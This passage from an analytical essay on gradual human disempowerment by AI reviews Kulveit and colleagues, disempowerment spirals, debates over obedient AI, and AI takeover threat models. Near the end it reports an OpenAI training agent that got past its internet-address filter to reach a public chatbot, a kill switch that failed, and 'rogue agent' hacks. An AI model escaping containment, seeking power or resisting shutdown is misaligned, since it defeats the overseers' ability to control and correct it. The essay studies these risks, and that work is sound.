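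Meanwhile, companies that want quick answers write contracts that send their disputes to AI arbitrators or to courts abroad. The human courts are left with a growing backlog and the people who can't go elsewhere. Although the training succeeded, the attempt stalls because public patience and money run out before the judges have a law they can understand.

A less ambitious plan might work better. After the 1994 genocide, Rwanda had few surviving judges and more than 100,000 suspects in prison. Villages elected ordinary people as judges, and between 2005 and 2012 these community courts tried more than a million cases. They gave defendants weak protection and did not try crimes by the side that had won the war. But they could work without trained lawyers partly because everyone understood what murder was. The imaginary country could likewise start with serious crimes, where the law is fairly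 simple and companies have little reason to care about speed.

### How one repair can create another dependence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture can do harm as easily as good. People who had lost their economic influence could try to regain it by having the state regulate companies, but companies can also lobby the state. There are also separate incentives to replace people in each system, so the one they are relying on may be coming to depend less on them too.

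Kulveit and colleagues' main example is redistribution. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would have money again, but the government would have leverage over them because it could threaten to stop paying. The paper describes this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. The same can happen with culture, since a government that protects citizens from harmful AI-made media gains power over what they see and hear.

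Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature did not have to pay the full amount. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised to restore it, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula gives. Even voters could not fully protect an income that depended on the state, though they kept a good part of it.

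Redistribution would still leave people better off than having neither work nor income, and it would give them time to organize. Shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on the government than a yearly payment would, because the government would have to seize the shares to cut their income, instead of just paying less.

### Spirals that run down and up

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes a more general pattern in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. Its opening example is a city where organized criminals frighten witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes it easier to frighten and corrupt more of them. The essay divides this capacity into working out what to do, being able to do it, and acting together, and a threat that weakens one often weakens the others.

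At some point the victim can no longer recover without outside help. According to the essay, this point typically comes well before the victim is at its weakest, so people could pass it while they still had considerable influence. The essay admits that it has no tight argument that most existential risks work this way. If they do, a global loss of influence would be especially dangerous, because humanity as a whole has nobody outside it to ask for help, as a city can ask its national government.

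Sicily shows that such a spiral can reverse. For decades, few people would testify against the Mafia, partly because courts seldom convicted its members. In 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, a senior member, began to cooperate with investigators, and in 1987 a court in Palermo convicted more than 300 defendants. The Mafia murdered two of the leading magistrates in 1992, but many more members agreed to testify in the following years. The first successes made later ones easier, with a great deal of help from the Italian state.

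Suppose that every unit of capacity people regain allows them to regain *g* more. The total gain from one initial unit is then

$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

if *g* is below 1. At 0.5 the initial effort counts double, and at 0.9 it counts tenfold. At 1 or above, recovery continues by itself until something else limits it. So the fact that losses reinforce each other does not show that they are permanent. It may mean that small efforts fail while a large enough one restores nearly everything.

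However, repairing one loss does not always repair another. Workers need skills to have leverage, but relearning them won't restore it if AI still does the job for less. Coordination may be a better place to start, because people can rebuild it even if no one needs their work. An organized population can then pay for schools and investigate its institutions.

### If AI still does what people ask

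A humanity with no outsiders to help it might get help from obedient AI, meaning AI that does what the people instructing it intend. Alignment training is not yet reliable enough to guarantee such obedience. If it becomes so, people could ask AI to train judges, explain the law, mediate between rival countries and then hand back the courts. They would not need to recover one capacity before starting on another.

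In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could make AI obedient at little extra cost. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power. Out of self-interest alone, they could ask an AI system whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and refuse it if the answer was yes. In his view, AI could even run every company without disempowering people, as long as people decided how to spend the profits.

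Greenblatt concedes that the argument could in principle fail if everyone's pursuit of power harmed others so much that people ended up worse off overall, but he has not seen a plausible account of how that would happen. Another critic, Fabien Roger, asked how shareholders would lose their wealth, and why a politician couldn't win by opposing the building of gold statues for AI gods while everyone starved. Both critics find it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power, or that AI would seek power for itself.

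Gideon Futerman (posting as GideonF, 2025) disagrees. His *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* lists eight ways people could lose their influence for good even if they could switch AI off. In one, AI seeks power and takes over. The others include people willingly giving AI power, laws entrenching AI's position, AI-driven culture changing what people value, and shutdown doing too much damage. In most of these cases, people would lose their influence even if the AI obeyed every order, because of who gave the orders, what they wanted, or the damage a shutdown would do.

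### Who gives the orders

Obedient AI helps a population only if somebody can give it the right order. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies and governments, not private individuals, develop and deploy most AI. In an example from the discussion, an AI system is perfectly obedient, but not to the person who asks it how to escape gradual disempowerment. It answers that the government needs massive reform, but that it can't legally advise on destabilizing the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

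Leaders might not be in full control either, because prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions as much as they direct them. In another scenario, officials disagree about whether a government's AI system should put world peace or national interests first, and factions compete to edit its instructions. The system ends up helping one part of the state grow, although nobody asked for exactly that.

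Laws could also let AI keep some of what it controls even when people order it to hand it over. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They hope these rights would give people and AI a reason to trade instead of trying to destroy each other. The rights make most sense for AI with goals of its own, and obedient AI would hardly need them. But if courts protected AI systems' property, people could no longer count on getting it back by asking.

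Even if people give the orders, they may be a tiny group. Futerman defines permanent disempowerment as humanity as a whole losing all meaningful influence over civilization. If three people directed all the world's AI, humanity would not meet that definition, but nearly everyone would have lost their influence, and obedient AI police would make it harder to regain. Everyone else's best hope would be that one of the three, or an heir, decided to share power, as Bhutan's kings did. Because the AI would be obedient, the rulers could end their rule whenever they wanted.

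### What rivals would do

A government that asked AI to hand back control might lose to one that did not. In the discussion of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues describe two teams of people and AI. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, they expect the first team to win, but its people would no longer be in power.

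Greenblatt replies that the second team would give up very little. Its AI could pursue power just as effectively while letting people decide what the power was ultimately for. Keeping people alive would also be cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of the world's output today and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy. If the teams started out equal, the second team would have almost an even chance of winning.

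Greenblatt also considers what would happen if obedience took extra work. Suppose the second team starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, then stops for a month to make its AI safer. It would still be ahead a third of the time. If the extra month had a 50 percent chance of being enough, the team would win with its people in charge in one case out of six, which is much worse than one in two but far from hopeless.

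Much depends on whether keeping people in charge lowers a country's output once or slows its growth every year. A country that starts equal in size to its rival, loses 10 percent of its output once, and then grows as fast as the rival stays at 90 percent of the rival's size. If it instead grows by 17 percent a year while the rival grows by 18 percent, its relative size halves about every 81 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect a continuing loss, because people may need hours or weeks to make an informed decision that AI could make in seconds.

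Like reserving only a few offices for people, taking back only the power to set the courts' goals would keep this cost down. AI would go on deciding ordinary cases, so a country would not have to pay for 5,000 human judges every year, but voters would still have to notice if AI ignored those goals.

### Whether people would ask

Steven Byrnes suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that merely gives people what they want will not supply foresight they lack. An obedient AI may help someone avoid conflict or protect a cherished belief and leave them worse off. Byrnes also imagines a dangerous race that continues because only half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop it, while the other half think the idea is stupid.

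AI could encourage people to want their influence back, but then it would be steering them instead of just obeying them. Some people who had come to depend on AI might also defend it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that devoted users could resist attempts to shut AI down, and that some people might see switching off a humanlike AI as murder.

But if AI would still obey a majority after 500 years, each new generation could ask for influence back, even if earlier ones had not. As long as AI kept obeying, the loss would be permanent only if the wish for influence died out or never again became strong enough among the people who could give the order.

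### Whether AI has to want power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it would take for powerful AI to disempower humanity. AI could gain power without taking any from people, just as a researcher who cures cancer can get rich while making others healthier. It might prefer trade to force, because force is risky. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and is most plausible if that AI is far more capable than people and has goals without limits, such as making as much money as possible forever. He thinks the arguments for expecting this are speculative.

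Bales studies AI that seizes power, so his conclusion does not rule out a gradual loss. He mentions that many systems with modest goals might together take away people's influence without aiming to, but sets that possibility aside. His analysis is more useful for judging whether the loss would last. AI with unlimited goals would have a reason to block every attempt people made to regain influence. A thousand companies and ministries with modest goals might outbid people for land or ignore their votes, but would have little reason to block a recovery that did not interfere with their own work.

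### What OpenAI could stop, and a society might not

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got onto the internet when it should have had only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the system that filtered internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

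AI companies could still stop training despite competition. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer. Its rival Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused some training too by early September. Both pauses were short, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither company was stopping altogether. Even a short stop can go wrong. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

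OpenAI still had engineers who could find the fault, managers with the authority to stop work, and time to wait. A disempowered society would lack all three. The pause mainly affected models in training and testing, which courts and hospitals did not need in order to operate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that if AI ran power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down might disrupt civilization itself. In July 2024, a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, and airlines canceled thousands of flights.

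*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends preparing an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let humanity halt advanced AI development whenever it decided to. For a society that already depends on AI, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest maintaining independent backup systems, retaining people with the necessary expertise, and rehearsing transitions. Obedient AI could make the transition easier by handing courts back to humans one at a time while it kept the others running. A country could practice while it still had human judges, for example by closing its AI courts for one week a year and seeing which cases piled up.
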